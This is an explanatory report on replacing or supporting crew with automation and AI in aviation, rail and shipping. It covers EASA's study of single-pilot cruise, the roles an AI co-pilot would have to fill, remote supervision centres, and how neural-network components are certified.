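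Automation should clearly show the operator every change of mode. The 777 displayed its change as "HOLD", a word whose meaning the pilot had to remember. "Speed not controlled" would have been clearer. Designers should reserve loud alerts for changes that remove a protection or hand a control to someone else.

A frightened operator should be able to take control with one familiar action that has the same effect in every mode. The override should also be hard to trigger by accident, so Garmin designed its touchscreen to keep passengers' hands away from the autopilot disconnect button. An override that returns every task at once can overload the person who uses it. The King Air's crew, for example, might have preferred to take over the radio and leave the flying to the machine.

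These rules are harder to apply to a learned component, because the crew cannot trace how it reached a decision. If a camera system classifies an officer as asleep and transfers the steering, the display could at least show what the system measured, such as closed eyes for 10 seconds, and who now has the steering. An officer who had only been squinting into the sun could then see the mistake and take the steering back.

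## Whether an AI can stand in for the second pilot

An airliner's second pilot checks the first pilot's actions, shares the work, takes over if the first pilot is incapacitated, and gives a second opinion on difficult decisions. An AI co-pilot replacing this person would have to do all four jobs about as well as a human colleague, and nobody has yet shown that one can. EASA has, however, commissioned a detailed study of what is lost when the second pilot is absent.

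European rules require two pilots at the controls of every commercial jet, and of any other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats, according to EASA. But under a procedure called controlled rest, a tired pilot can sleep in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes during the cruise while the other flies alone. Hilditch et al. (2020) followed 44 pilots at a long-haul airline, who took controlled rest on 46 per cent of 239 flights.

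### The proposal to fly the cruise with one pilot

Aircraft manufacturers want to extend this practice. One pilot would fly the cruise alone for 120 to 150 minutes at a time while the other slept, and both would be at the controls for take-off and landing. EASA calls this extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO). Many long flights now carry a third or fourth pilot so that the others can rest, and eMCO is meant to reduce the number of pilots on board.

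The manufacturers argue that cockpit automation is already good enough for one pilot to manage long stretches of cruise, and that new systems, procedures and training would fill the remaining gaps. Airlines already leave one pilot alone for shorter periods during controlled rest, which supports their case. However, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, expect an economic benefit only if regulators also let crews work longer duty periods, and they found no sign of such a change. Without longer duty periods, airlines would mainly face the cost of new equipment and training.

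Pilots' unions, including the European Cockpit Association and the US Air Line Pilots Association, oppose extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO). They consider a second pilot at the controls essential to safety and believe the main motive for removing one is to cut costs. They also fear that eMCO would lead to airliners with only one pilot on board, which EASA's project examined as a possible later stage.

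### How the researchers studied it

The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) and the German Aerospace Centre (DLR) carried out the study and published their final report in June 2025. They described how a two-pilot crew handles situations ranging from a routine radio call to a fire, then worked out what would change if one pilot were asleep. Their evidence came from published research, interviews with industry, a large survey of European pilots and two simulator experiments. The simulators had conventional automation and no AI co-pilot, so the experiments show what an AI would have to do but not how well it would do it.

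*Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) describes the first experiment, in which five crews flew an A320 simulator. The pilots arrived at 3 a.m. after about three and a half hours' sleep. From 6:30 the captain flew alone while the first officer slept in his seat with electrodes on his face to record his sleep. Two crews completed the full 150-minute rest segment. The other three learned after 67 minutes that their destination had closed, so the captain had to wake the first officer, and three minutes later an engine caught fire. The first two crews faced the same fire 40 minutes after their rest segment ended.

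In the second experiment, described in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) had nine crews each fly two scenarios in an A350 simulator. In one, a passenger's illness came and went for 35 minutes until a doctor on board asked for an immediate landing. In the other, one hydraulic system failed while a pilot was alone, and a second failed as the captain sat down again. The captains waited outside the simulator and did not sleep. To allow for grogginess, the procedure barred them from acting or taking part in decisions for 15 minutes after they were called back.

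### Checking the other pilot's work

A pilot can read back a controller's heading correctly and then set a different one. A colleague who hears the instruction and sees the setting may catch the mistake, which a lone pilot would have to notice unaided. In the A350 experiment, one pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first hydraulic failure. He noticed only because switching it off triggered another warning, and he blamed the slip on his workload.

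Software can do some of this checking. A conventional program could compare a heading sent by data link with the autopilot setting. If the controller gives the heading by radio, a speech recogniser, which is a learned component, would first have to transcribe it correctly. Niedermeier and Buch also suggest a system that checks irreversible actions, such as shutting down an engine, before they take effect. Zon and Roelen expect machines to be able to check some predictable tasks, but not every task and decision.

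A machine that checks for only some kinds of error may let more errors through than a human second pilot, even if it catches those kinds more reliably. Suppose a pilot makes 10 errors in 1,000 tasks and a human colleague catches nine of them, leaving one. Suppose also that 80 per cent of errors are predictable, and that a machine catches 99 per cent of those but none of the others. The machine then catches 0.80 × 0.99 = 79 per cent of all errors and leaves about two, twice as many as the colleague.

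An AI second pilot has to match a fallible human colleague. On Asiana Flight 214, three pilots in the cockpit failed to act on the falling airspeed in time. A machine that monitored only airspeed would have had an easier task than a person with many things to monitor.

### Sharing the work

After each A350 scenario, pilots rated their mental workload from 0 to 10. In the medical emergency, the median for the pilot flying was 3.0 while alone and 4.0 once the captain was back on duty. In the hydraulic failure, it was 7.9 alone and 6.8 with both pilots on duty. Individual ratings varied widely. Two pilots rated the part of the hydraulic failure they flew alone at 10, and two rated it at 0.

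These figures probably understate the work of a pilot who is truly alone. In 11 of the 18 runs the captain broke the 15-minute rule and started to help, for instance by calculating the landing distance. The autopilot also kept working after both hydraulic failures, which Niedermeier and Buch consider essential for a lone pilot. Several participants said the same failures would be much harder to manage in a less automated aircraft such as the A320.

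Existing technology comes closer to covering this job than any of the second pilot's other three. The A350 already displays the steps of a failure checklist in order. In the simulator, though, crews had to enter the failure by hand into the program that calculates landing distance. An automatic link, which some aircraft have, would save time and remove a chance of error.

However, most of a cruise is quiet, and a lone pilot then has too little to do. Four of the five captains in the A320 experiment reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several believed they had briefly fallen asleep. The experiment can't show how much of this came from being alone, because the captains had slept little and could not drink coffee, and there was no comparison group with two pilots awake. Marsman, Karwal and Simons (2024) reviewed the literature for the same project in *Report on pilot fatigue and human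 performance* and found no good evidence on the effect of being alone in a cockpit for so long.

### Taking over from an incapacitated pilot

US accident records from 1980 to 1989, cited in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), show how much a second pilot matters when the other is incapacitated. Charter and similar flights had 32 cases of pilot incapacitation and 32 deaths, all on single-pilot flights. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely each time. The gap might be narrower today, because the small aircraft of the 1980s had far less automation than a modern airliner.

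Sudden, complete incapacitation is very rare. EASA's *Report on pilot incapacitation management* puts it at no more than about one in a million flight hours for pilots aged 55 to 64, or about once in 385,000 segments of two and a half hours. Partial or subtle incapacitation, in which a pilot sits upright but no longer thinks clearly, seems to be far more common. In the project's survey, pilots reported noticing it in a colleague about twice in 1,000 flight hours, or once in 200 such segments. This figure is rough because the survey did not define the term and the answers probably include severe tiredness.

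The main technical problem is detecting that a pilot is incapacitated. In a 1971 simulator study, pilots took an average of 90 seconds, and anywhere from 30 seconds to 4 minutes, to notice a colleague's subtle incapacitation. A colleague can notice sweating, a change in skin colour or an odd decision, and can ask a question. Sensors measure only part of this. Eye trackers can lose the eyes behind sunglasses or in changing light, and heart monitors react to arm movements. If engineers tune a system to avoid false warnings, it may take several minutes to recognise that a pilot is asleep or dead. European data protection law also restricts the use of such medical data.

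Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes. If the pilot collapsed at a random moment, the next check would come seven and a half minutes later on average, five times as long as a colleague took to notice in the 1971 study. The crew member might also miss a subtle problem, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

Once a system has detected the problem, it has to keep the aircraft safe until the other pilot arrives. This part looks more achievable, since Garmin's Emergency Autoland can already land a small aircraft without a pilot's help.

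A second person in the cockpit also protects against a pilot who means harm. In 2015, after the captain left the cockpit, a Germanwings co-pilot locked him out and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. Long solo segments would give such a pilot more opportunities.

### Waking the pilot who is asleep

Under eMCO the second pilot is still on board but may not be able to help immediately if woken from sleep. Zon and Roelen cite research in which sleep inertia, the grogginess and impaired thinking that follow waking, lasted up to 35 minutes. Air France 447 hit the sea less than five minutes after its autopilot disconnected. In an emergency that fast, the lone pilot would have to cope without a fully alert colleague.

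The A320 experiment found no clear effect of sleep inertia on how fast crews dealt with the engine fire. The first officers whose sleep the researchers could measure had slept 38 minutes on average and been awake for about 4 minutes when the fire started. The table gives the average time from the fire warning to each action.

| Action | Segment completed, 2 crews | Woken early, 3 crews |
|---|---|---|
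| Fire button pushed | 0.9 min | 1.0 min |
| First extinguisher released | 1.0 min | 1.2 min |
| Second extinguisher released | 1.8 min | 2.0 min |
| Fire warning cleared | 2.3 min | 6.1 min |

Much of the difference in the last row comes from one crew that took 11 minutes, and clearing the warning is not urgent. But in one of the three crews woken early, the first officer did not feel fit to act, so the captain did both jobs and checked his own work as best he could.

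These results are weak evidence that sleep inertia is harmless. The researchers had planned for ten crews to fly both versions, but recruited only five in ten months and could not run statistical tests. They measured speed, although sleep inertia generally affects accuracy more. The first officers also woke from light sleep in the morning, and waking from deep sleep at night would probably have been worse.

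Crews woken early said it was hard to work as a team again, partly because the first officer had been out of touch for so long. One captain worked more slowly to give his colleague time to wake up. Zon and Roelen recommend that the waking pilot first read a summary of what has happened, and that the two pilots hold a proper briefing once the urgent actions are done and the grogginess has worn off. Crews may not be able to keep to a fixed waiting time in a real emergency. In the A350 experiment, most of the captains could not sit and watch for 15 minutes, even though they were fully awake.

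Two practical problems remain. The lone pilot is not allowed to leave the seat during a segment, which lasts about as long as healthy pilots go between toilet visits, a little over two hours. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds before they can no longer act usefully. In that time, the sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what is happening and put on an oxygen mask.

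### A second opinion

In the medical emergency, one pilot decided alone to divert to Lisbon and overlooked that the airport had closed because of strong crosswinds. When the captain returned, the crew went through the options together, found the mistake and chose Faro instead. In this case, the error would have caused a delay of only a few minutes.

Pilots also made other decisions alone. Niedermeier and Buch describe six runs out of 18 in which the pilot flying chose to divert before the captain returned, but in their summary they count eight and write that crews later changed four of those choices. Other pilots waited for the captain, which also has drawbacks. One continued towards Iceland with a double hydraulic failure, getting farther from the airports in Britain as he waited.

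The lone pilot also has to decide when to wake the resting pilot. In the medical emergency, four of the nine pilots called the captain after the first or second message from the cabin, and five waited until the doctor asked to land. Participants said that a first officer might hesitate to wake a captain without a very good reason. If the airline had planned a longer flight that relied on the captain's rest, cutting that rest short might force the aircraft to land before its destination. A machine could remove some of this pressure by applying clear criteria for waking the captain, but pilots would still have to judge the unclear cases.

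Several participants wanted a system that recommends airports based on weather and landing distance. It would need its own up-to-date information, because if it used the same outdated weather report as the pilot, it could confirm the pilot's mistake.

### What EASA concluded and what it plans

Zon and Roelen conclude that nobody can currently show eMCO to be at least as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls. The biggest gaps are in detecting incapacitation, cross-checking and managing sleep inertia.

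This does not prove that eMCO is unsafe. Manufacturers had not shared details of all the systems they plan, including those for monitoring the pilot on duty and briefing the one who has just woken, so the researchers could not judge how well these would work. The simulator samples were also too small to estimate risks. But manufacturers would have to prove that eMCO is safe, and the study gives regulators good reason not to assume that unseen systems will close the gaps.

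EASA accepted the conclusion for current cockpits. In the 2025 edition of its European Plan for Aviation Safety, it shifted its efforts to advanced flight-deck technology for crews of two. In the longer term, it envisages a "smart cockpit" that would reduce workload, monitor the crew's performance and alertness, detect incapacitation and guard against security threats. The benefit of such systems would first have to be proven with two pilots at the controls. EASA has not said when it might reconsider smaller crews.

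This order is sensible because a system can build up a record while a human colleague is still there to catch its errors. But that record would not show whether a monitor that works well as an extra safeguard is good enough as the only one, or whether pilots would behave differently when they are alone with it.

### Assistants under test

Several experimental systems do parts of the second pilot's job, and some of them act on the controls. In 2023 Airbus announced flight tests of DragonFly on an A350-1000. According to Airbus, the system is meant to choose an airport if the crew is incapacitated, fly there and land, using cameras and computer vision to help it land. The announcement did not give a failure rate.

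Air-Guardian, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented in 2023, shares control with the pilot. It tracks where the pilot is looking and compares this with the parts of the camera image that most influence its own neural network. If the two differ too much, the system takes more of the control. The researchers reported that it lowered risk and helped pilots reach their target points more often. They tested it on simple navigation tasks, which are much less complex than an airliner emergency with two failed systems and several possible airports.

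Other assistants only advise. Researchers in the European project HAIKU developed one that looks for signs of startle in the pilot's physiological signals and then directs their attention to the instruments that matter. Such help might have been useful on Air France 447, but it is difficult to test realistically in a simulator.

In 2016, NASA tested a conventional planning program that recommended airports for diverted flights and could also show the risks and its reasoning. Twelve airline-qualified pilots used it while acting as dispatchers on the ground. The more the program showed, the more the pilots trusted it and the less they checked its recommendations. Less checking is fine if the advice is good, but a lone pilot has no colleague to question bad advice.

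Language models could advise on a wider range of problems. In 2024 Fan Li and colleagues tested a "virtual co-pilot" for single-pilot flying, based on a model that reads both text and images. It used the pilot's request and the instrument readings to find the right procedure in the manuals. It assessed the situation correctly in 90.5 per cent of cases and retrieved the right procedure in 86.5 per cent. Newer models would probably do better, but the test did not show whether a pilot under pressure would notice a wrong answer. A fluently worded procedure for the wrong failure could be worse than no advice, because the pilot would lose time following it.

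## Supervising vehicles from a remote centre

A company can move a crew member to a remote operations centre instead of replacing them with software. Every observation and command then has to cross a data link, and the move saves staff only if one person can supervise several vehicles.

### The loop between vehicle and centre

In 2025 the Dutch railway NS and the train maker CAF tested a driverless train that a remote driver could stop and drive from Utrecht, 116 km away. Braakman, Lammers and colleagues (2026), in *Results of automatically stabling a train*, describe the trial. Its remote control followed the usual loop:

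1. Cameras on the vehicle film its surroundings, and its computers report speed, position and faults.
2. A data link carries the video and data to the centre.
3. A display shows them to the operator.
4. The operator sends a command, such as braking.
5. The vehicle carries it out, and the operator sees the result after another trip across the link.

A vehicle also needs an onboard fallback for when the link fails.

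Suppose the control loop adds a half-second delay, not counting the operator's thinking time. A train at 80 km/h travels 11 metres in that time, so a remote driver can compensate by braking slightly earlier. An aircraft is harder to fly by hand with this delay, because a pilot who corrects a roll sees the effect late, may correct again, and then has to undo the excess. Remote pilots of large drones therefore usually give the autopilot a heading and an altitude. Delay matters even less if the operator only sends a ship a new route.

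The vehicle must also detect when the link has failed. Vehicle and centre can exchange short messages continuously, and the onboard computer declares the link lost if none arrives for a set time. If that time is very short, every gap in mobile coverage stops the train, but if it is 10 seconds, a remotely driven train at 40 km/h travels 111 metres with nobody in control. Video can also freeze while the link still works, so the display should show how old the picture is.

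### What the operator no longer sees, hears and feels

An officer on the bridge feels the ship slamming into waves and can slow down before the cargo shifts. Unusual vibration may reveal an engine problem before any alarm does. The officer also hears other ships' fog signals. Microphones can relay these to shore, but their direction is harder to judge through a loudspeaker.

Cameras trade width of view against detail. One camera on the Dutch train spreads 1,216 pixels over 48 degrees, or about 25 per degree, while a person with normal eyesight can distinguish about 60 per degree. Another has 129 pixels per degree but covers only 16 degrees. These cameras feed the train's obstacle detector, but a remote operator's cameras involve the same trade-off. The operator also has to know which camera to select, whereas an officer on a ship's bridge can turn round to look.

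The operator also loses direct contact with the crew. In a Norwegian project that moves ships' engineers ashore, a technician at the centre told Workboat365 (*Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*) that "it's the dialogue with the crew that makes it work". On a ship without a crew, the operator would have nobody to ask, and nobody to free a jammed valve or fight a fire by hand.

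Teknisk Ukeblad's *12 grunner til at sjøfolk har lav tillit til selvkjørende skip* reports on a study of written answers from 1,009 captains and mates on Norwegian ships. Some worried about who would evacuate the passengers, or how an autonomous ship would handle a total power failure. Their answers show which tasks a designer has to reassign, but don't measure how often a remote crew would fail at them.

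### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Robotics researchers call the number of vehicles one person can handle the fan-out:

fan-out = (time a vehicle can be left alone ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1

If a ship can be left alone for 20 minutes and each intervention takes 5, the fan-out is 20 ÷ 5 + 1 = 5. The operator helps one ship, then the other four in turn, and returns to the first just as it needs help again.

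The formula works only if the ships ask for help in perfect rotation. Each of the five needs attention for 5 minutes in every 25, or 20 per cent of the time. If they do so independently, the probability that two or more need it at the same moment is:

1 − 0.8⁵ − (5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴) ≈ 1 − 0.33 − 0.41 = 0.26

With five ships, the operator therefore has nothing to do about a third of the time, and more than one ship to deal with about a quarter of the time. A ship that calls at a random moment during another's 5-minute intervention waits 2.5 minutes on average. In the earlier example of two ships on a collision course, the operator had only 1 minute to spare. With three ships, the probability of simultaneous calls falls to about 10 per cent.

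Ships often have problems at the same time, because fog, a satellite failure or a faulty software update can affect a whole fleet. If all five ships call at once, the last waits 20 minutes. Ramidi argues in *The MASS Code*, an opinion article, that companies should staff for the worst demand they can credibly expect, not for the average workload. This rule is safer, but it removes much of the saving.

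Another weakness is that the formula counts only the time spent on interventions. If the operator must also catch errors that the automation does not report, 20 minutes is too long to leave a ship unwatched. In the simulator study by Veitch and colleagues, participants already did worse with three ships than with one.

Kongsberg Maritime, a Norwegian supplier of ship systems, is developing a way for shore crews to share the work of supervising ships. According to SINTEF's *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*, a crew's screens normally show only the most critical information from each ship. If one ship has a problem, the screens switch to a detailed view of it. If several have problems at once, another shore crew takes over responsibility. That crew has to be free and, like a master called to the bridge, has to work out what is happening from the beginning.

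### The Dutch driverless runs

The Dutch train completed 49 runs in GoA4, the driverless grade, between June and September 2025. It covered about 392 km in 9 hours and 45 minutes, mostly on the 8 km line between Hengelo and Enschede. The train carried no passengers but ran among scheduled services. A safety driver and a test supervisor, either of whom could stop the run, were on board throughout. Braakman and colleagues excluded runs that staff had to drive by hand for technical or operational reasons, so the 49 runs do not show how often the system was unavailable.

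A conventional automatic train operation (ATO) system drove the train, while a neural network trained on 8,835 images detected people, trains, buffer stops and road vehicles. In early tests, faults in the collision avoidance system forced the safety driver to intervene as the train approached obstacles. After engineers fixed these faults, the train stopped at least 15 metres short of buffer stops and other trains, and the team reported no missed obstacles. The system raised false alarms for people standing safely behind the platform line and, in curves, for trains on the next track.

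The detection tests were easy. The train moved at 20 km/h in dry daylight, and a mannequin in a reflective vest stood in for a person on the track. The team made at least ten of these runs. A detector that missed one person in four would still have about a 6 per cent chance of passing ten runs. On a separate set of 600 images, the network missed some obstacles, mainly distant ones and those in crowds or groups of parked vehicles.

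The detector's range also limits how fast the train can travel and still stop in time. In stationary tests, the cameras used on the moving train had consistently detected people up to 50 metres away. Braakman and colleagues calculate that a train at 34 km/h needs 50 metres to stop, including 1 second to react, and conclude that the system could support speeds up to that. But at 34 km/h, the train would stop right in front of a person detected at 50 metres. By the same calculation, keeping the 15-metre gap would require a limit of about 28 km/h.

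At 80 km/h the train needs 247 metres to stop, so if the detector picked up a person 50 metres ahead, the train would still hit them at about 75 km/h. Braakman and colleagues give the top test speed as 80 km/h in one passage and 125 km/h in another, but the detector could not have prevented such a collision at either speed.

Localisation caused other early problems. Trains normally fix their position when they pass beacons in the track, but this train needed a position fix before it moved. New software compared the train's estimated position with a digital map of the beacons, and after some adjustment it gave reliable starting positions. On some early runs, the train had localisation problems or could not resume automatic driving after its intermediate stop, and the safety driver had to drive it manually. If a run ended short of its planned endpoint, the system could not finish it properly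 or switch to the cab at the other end. After each automatic cab activation, somebody still had to enter the train's running number.

In tests dedicated to remote intervention, the remote driver switched to remote driving and continued the journey, both after deliberately stopping the train and after the automation had stopped it by itself. Braakman and colleagues report no failures, but they don't say how many times the drivers tried this. They also left out degraded situations, such as train failures and emergencies, and describe no test in which the link failed.

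A trial of this size can show that the parts work together on a real railway, and it is good at exposing integration faults, as it did here. But it is too short to show that serious failures are rare. Even if nothing had gone wrong in 9 hours and 45 minutes, we could say with 95 per cent confidence only that failures happen no more often than about once every three and a quarter hours. CAF's *ATO in the Netherlands* reports further trials in heavy rain and night-time snow, but gives no failure figures.

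### Ships with support from shore

Japan's MEGURI2040 programme has put four ships with autonomous navigation into commercial service: a passenger ferry, two container ships and a ship that carries vehicles and trailers. The Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026) announced in March that all four had passed the transport ministry's inspections. The foundation, which finances the programme, describes the ships as "Level 4", a term originally used for cars that need no human intervention under certain conditions.

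In NYK's *MEGURI2040 Fully Autonomous Ship Program Solving Social Issues by Developing World-leading Technologies* (2026), the project director, Satoru Kuwahara, says the bridge may be unmanned but the crew still stay on the ship. They can step in when traffic is heavy or the system becomes unstable. The ministry's final approval allows the crew to operate the ship without its developers present. JST, Japan's science and technology agency, reports that the ferry's operator plans to wait until the crew know the autonomous functions better before using them fully.

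Kuwahara also explains how companies could reduce crews. A coastal cargo ship of 749 gross tons normally has six people for navigation watches, working in pairs over three shifts. If the system replaced one person on each watch, three would be enough, but the officer on watch would have no second person to notice a mistake or a collapse. The chief engineer could also move to a shore centre.

On 27 March 2026, one shore centre supported two of the ships at the same time. The Nippon.com article *Taking the Lead in Autonomous Navigation* reports that the container ship *Genbu* was docking in Tokyo while the ferry sailed the Seto Inland Sea. Staff at a centre can send a new route, and the ship changes course to follow it. Commercial service shows that the ships can operate this way, but the foundation's announcement does not give the hours under autonomous control or the number of times crews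 intervened, so it is unclear how much the ships still depend on their crews.

Norway has started by moving the chief engineer's job ashore. The electric container ship *Yara Birkeland*, which has sailed under human supervision since 2022, shares a remote centre with *Marit* and *Therese*, two electric cargo vessels belonging to the grocery company ASKO. According to Workboat365, the project received approval in July 2025 to supervise one ship from shore and in October to supervise two per operator, then began a trial with three in February 2026. SINTEF reported that by June 2026 all three ships were sailing without a chief engineer on board, and one chief engineer in the centre oversaw them all.

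Kongsberg Maritime lists power management, ballast water and deck machinery among the systems the engineer can control from shore. The three-to-one ratio therefore applies only to engineering, while the navigators and captains stay on board. Most engineering faults probably leave more time to respond than a crossing vessel does, although a power failure in a narrow channel would not.

In June, *Marit* had two people aboard, who could take control if necessary. Kongsberg says *Yara Birkeland* originally had a crew of five, which was later cut to three and was due to fall to two once the technician moved ashore. If that technician is the chief engineer, the crew is probably now two. The project team next wants approval to move the navigator ashore, and then the captain.

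The operator of the Chinese container ship *Zhi Fei* says the ship made 353 voyages in 2025 and sails with 30 per cent fewer crew than a conventional ship, according to The Maritime Executive's *Chinese Ship Completes First Autonomous Docking and Cargo Handling* (2026). The operator also says the ship has cut the risk of human error by 80 per cent, but that figure means little without the method used to calculate it.

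### When the link fails

The right response to a lost link depends on where the vehicle is and how much it was relying on the operator. The table shows typical responses for vehicles with nobody on board who can drive them.

| Vehicle | Typical response | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Train | Brakes to a stop | It blocks the line until the link returns or staff reach it |
| Ship in traffic | Slows down or follows its planned route, avoids other vessels by itself and warns them | Other crews may misread its intentions, and wind or current may carry it aground |
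| Aircraft | Flies a route agreed in advance and signals the lost link to air traffic control | It must stay clear of other aircraft and land without further instructions |

When the link to the remote centre fails, a remotely driven train has to brake because nobody is watching the track, but a train that drives itself could continue. The Dutch train constantly checked its perception and localisation systems and stopped if either failed, but Braakman and colleagues do not list the link to Utrecht among the conditions for driving on. Continuing avoids a needless stop, but the operator can no longer stop the train in an emergency. Designers could let the train run to the next station and hold it there.

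Stopping is a poor general rule for a ship that loses its link. In a busy strait, other crews expect it to keep its course or give way as the collision regulations require, and an unexpected stop may create a danger. Losing the link is most dangerous when the operator is already making up for a failure on board. Suppose a ship needs help 20 per cent of the time and its link is down 0.5 per cent of the time. If these events are independent, they coincide 0.1 per cent of the time, or about 9 hours a year. They may coincide more often, because heavy rain can degrade both a camera image and a satellite signal.

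A second link helps if it uses a different network, antenna and power supply. A remotely controlled ship still needs a fallback it can carry out alone, which could be anchoring, or holding position with thrusters in calm water. In *What IMO’s MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, Kasimatis lists connectivity and fallback among the questions still open after IMO adopted the Code.

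Large drones usually carry a lost-link route in their flight computer. In the United States, the transponder can broadcast the code 7400 so that air traffic controllers know nobody is commanding the aircraft and can keep other aircraft away. But the route helps only if the software follows it. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link, and a software fault stopped it from returning to base as programmed. It entered restricted airspace near Washington before its operators regained control.

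If an airliner has one pilot on board and another on the ground, losing the link would leave the onboard pilot alone. That is manageable if the pilot is well and the aircraft is working normally. But if the onboard pilot had collapsed and the ground pilot had taken over before the link was lost, the aircraft would have to select an airport and land automatically.

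## Producing evidence that a learned component is safe enough

Engineers have to show that an aircraft can land itself after losing its link before it is allowed to do so. For conventional software, they trace every written requirement to code and tests. A neural network has no written rules for its most important behaviour, so their evidence has to come from its training data, measurements and, for small networks, mathematical proof.

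### How engineers trace conventional software

Both the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and EASA accept DO-178C as the standard for software on board aircraft. It has five design assurance levels (DAL), from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. Developers break each system requirement down until it is detailed enough to code from, then link every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They can use these links to find missing functions, as well as code that matches no requirement and so may do something nobody asked for.

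Suppose a warning must sound when an aircraft is below 500 feet and its landing gear is up. The code is a single condition with two parts. After running the tests, engineers measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests exercised. At DAL A, they must also show that each part of a condition can change the result by itself. For this warning, that takes three tests: low with the gear up, low with the gear down, and high with the gear up. Only the first should trigger the warning. If some code doesn't run in any test, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

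The same logic applies to railway software under EN 50128 and its successor EN 50716, which the European standards body CENELEC published in 2023. Developers trace requirements through the design and code to the tests. The more dangerous a failure would be, the more independent the testers must be from the people who wrote the software.

These standards do not require developers to measure how often the software fails. Regulators accept this because a disciplined process should leave few errors, and decades of service support that belief.

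### Where the trace breaks for a neural network

In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a study for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) consider a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft in the middle of the runway after touchdown. A neural network uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle at which it is pointing. The flight management system and autopilot use these estimates to steer.

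The network is tiny, with about 2,300 parameters. It takes 128 brightness values and passes them through layers of 16, 8 and 8 neurons. One requirement is that it compute the angle between the aircraft and the centre line, but no engineer can point to the parameters that do this, or say what any single parameter is for. *Formal and Practical Elements*, a 2023 paper on certification, says the two-way link between requirements and implementation fails at this point.

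Structural coverage also stops being useful. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100 per cent coverage. The program that runs the network is mostly multiplication and addition, and engineers can trace it in the usual way. The standards for this program still apply, but meeting them does not show that the network's parameters are right.

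Safety evidence is easier to produce when a network imitates a known algorithm, because engineers can run the original algorithm on any input and compare the answers. When the input is a camera image, someone has to supply the right answer. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, using a small network in place of a slower calculation. Collins and the FAA agreed on what evidence would support it at DAL D, the lowest level at which a failure still matters for safety.

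### Learning assurance for a runway camera

Learning assurance is planned evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the resulting model performs well enough, including on inputs that were not in its training data.

Engineers would start by specifying the camera's operational design domain (ODD), including the types of runway, the light and weather, the aircraft's speed and how far it may be from the centre line. They would also need to consider combinations of these conditions, because a low sun on a wet runway can cause glare that neither causes alone.

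They then set requirements for the data, such as how many images they need of each condition and how accurately the labels must give the aircraft's position and angle. In the study by Paul and colleagues, the low-level requirement is about data instead of code. The training data must include all known variations in the input that can affect the output.

Next, they collect the data and check it against those requirements. Paul and colleagues used public images from a flight simulator, which supplies exact labels. The images show one runway at Grant County International Airport in Washington State, taken from a camera on the right wing of a simulated Cessna, but the proposed system has cameras on the nose and both wings. The images are good enough for developing a safety argument, but they should fail the data check for a real product.

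Engineers use one part of the data to train the model, another to choose between versions and a third to test the result. Paul and colleagues want the test data kept away from the developers, who might otherwise tune the model to it. During training, the developers record the data, settings and software they use. If the model later makes a strange error, investigators can look for its cause in that data.

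After training, engineers verify the model on the test data. The table shows the average squared error (lower is better) of three versions trained on different sets of images.

| Trained on | Afternoon test | Morning test | Overcast test | Night test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon images | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Night images | 71.1 | 69.6 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| Images from all four conditions | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

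The version trained on all conditions is the best of the three at night, but its error there is four to six times as high as in the other conditions. Its average error over all test images, about 6.4, would hide this weakness. The measure also adds the squared error in position to the squared error in angle, so it does not show how far the aircraft might be from the centre line. A useful requirement would set separate limits on the position and angle errors in each condition.

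The model must then work on the aircraft's computer, which may be slower and store numbers with fewer digits than the computer used for training. Engineers can run the model on the same images on both computers and compare the outputs. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, engineers can confirm that the installed model matches the trained one only after integrating it with the surrounding system or software.

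Once the system is in service, the operator records data so that engineers can detect changes, such as a new type of camera whose images might differ slightly from those the model was trained on. A run-time monitor can catch some unfamiliar inputs. Retraining the model changes its parameters, so the developers must then repeat much of the verification.

### The W-shaped process and ED-324

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V that runs down from requirements to code, then back up through tests at each level. EASA's process for learned components adds a second V, making a W.

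In the first V, engineers work from the component's requirements through its data and training, then verify the trained model. In the second, they implement the model on the target computer, integrate it and verify it against the system's requirements. At the peak between the two Vs, the model has passed its tests but has not yet run on the aircraft's hardware. This separation helps engineers tell whether an error comes from the learning or from the installation.

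The same W is the basis of ED-324, also known as ARP6983, a standard that the European body EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE International have been jointly drafting. The need for a new standard was clear early on. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) compared existing standards and guidelines with the planned learning-assurance objectives and found that only three covered more than half of the objectives.

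The draft covers aircraft and air traffic systems. It treats one or more models, together with the data processing they need, as a single "machine learning constituent". For the runway camera, this could include the software that crops and shrinks each image. Engineers would still use DO-178C for the software that implements the constituent.

SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, limits the first issue of the standard to models that developers train on labelled examples and freeze before use. That issue also covers systems only up to DAL C, so it would not cover the runway system, which Paul and colleagues assumed to be DAL A. It excludes human factors and information security. A developer could therefore meet every objective in it without showing that the crew can catch an AI co-pilot's mistakes.

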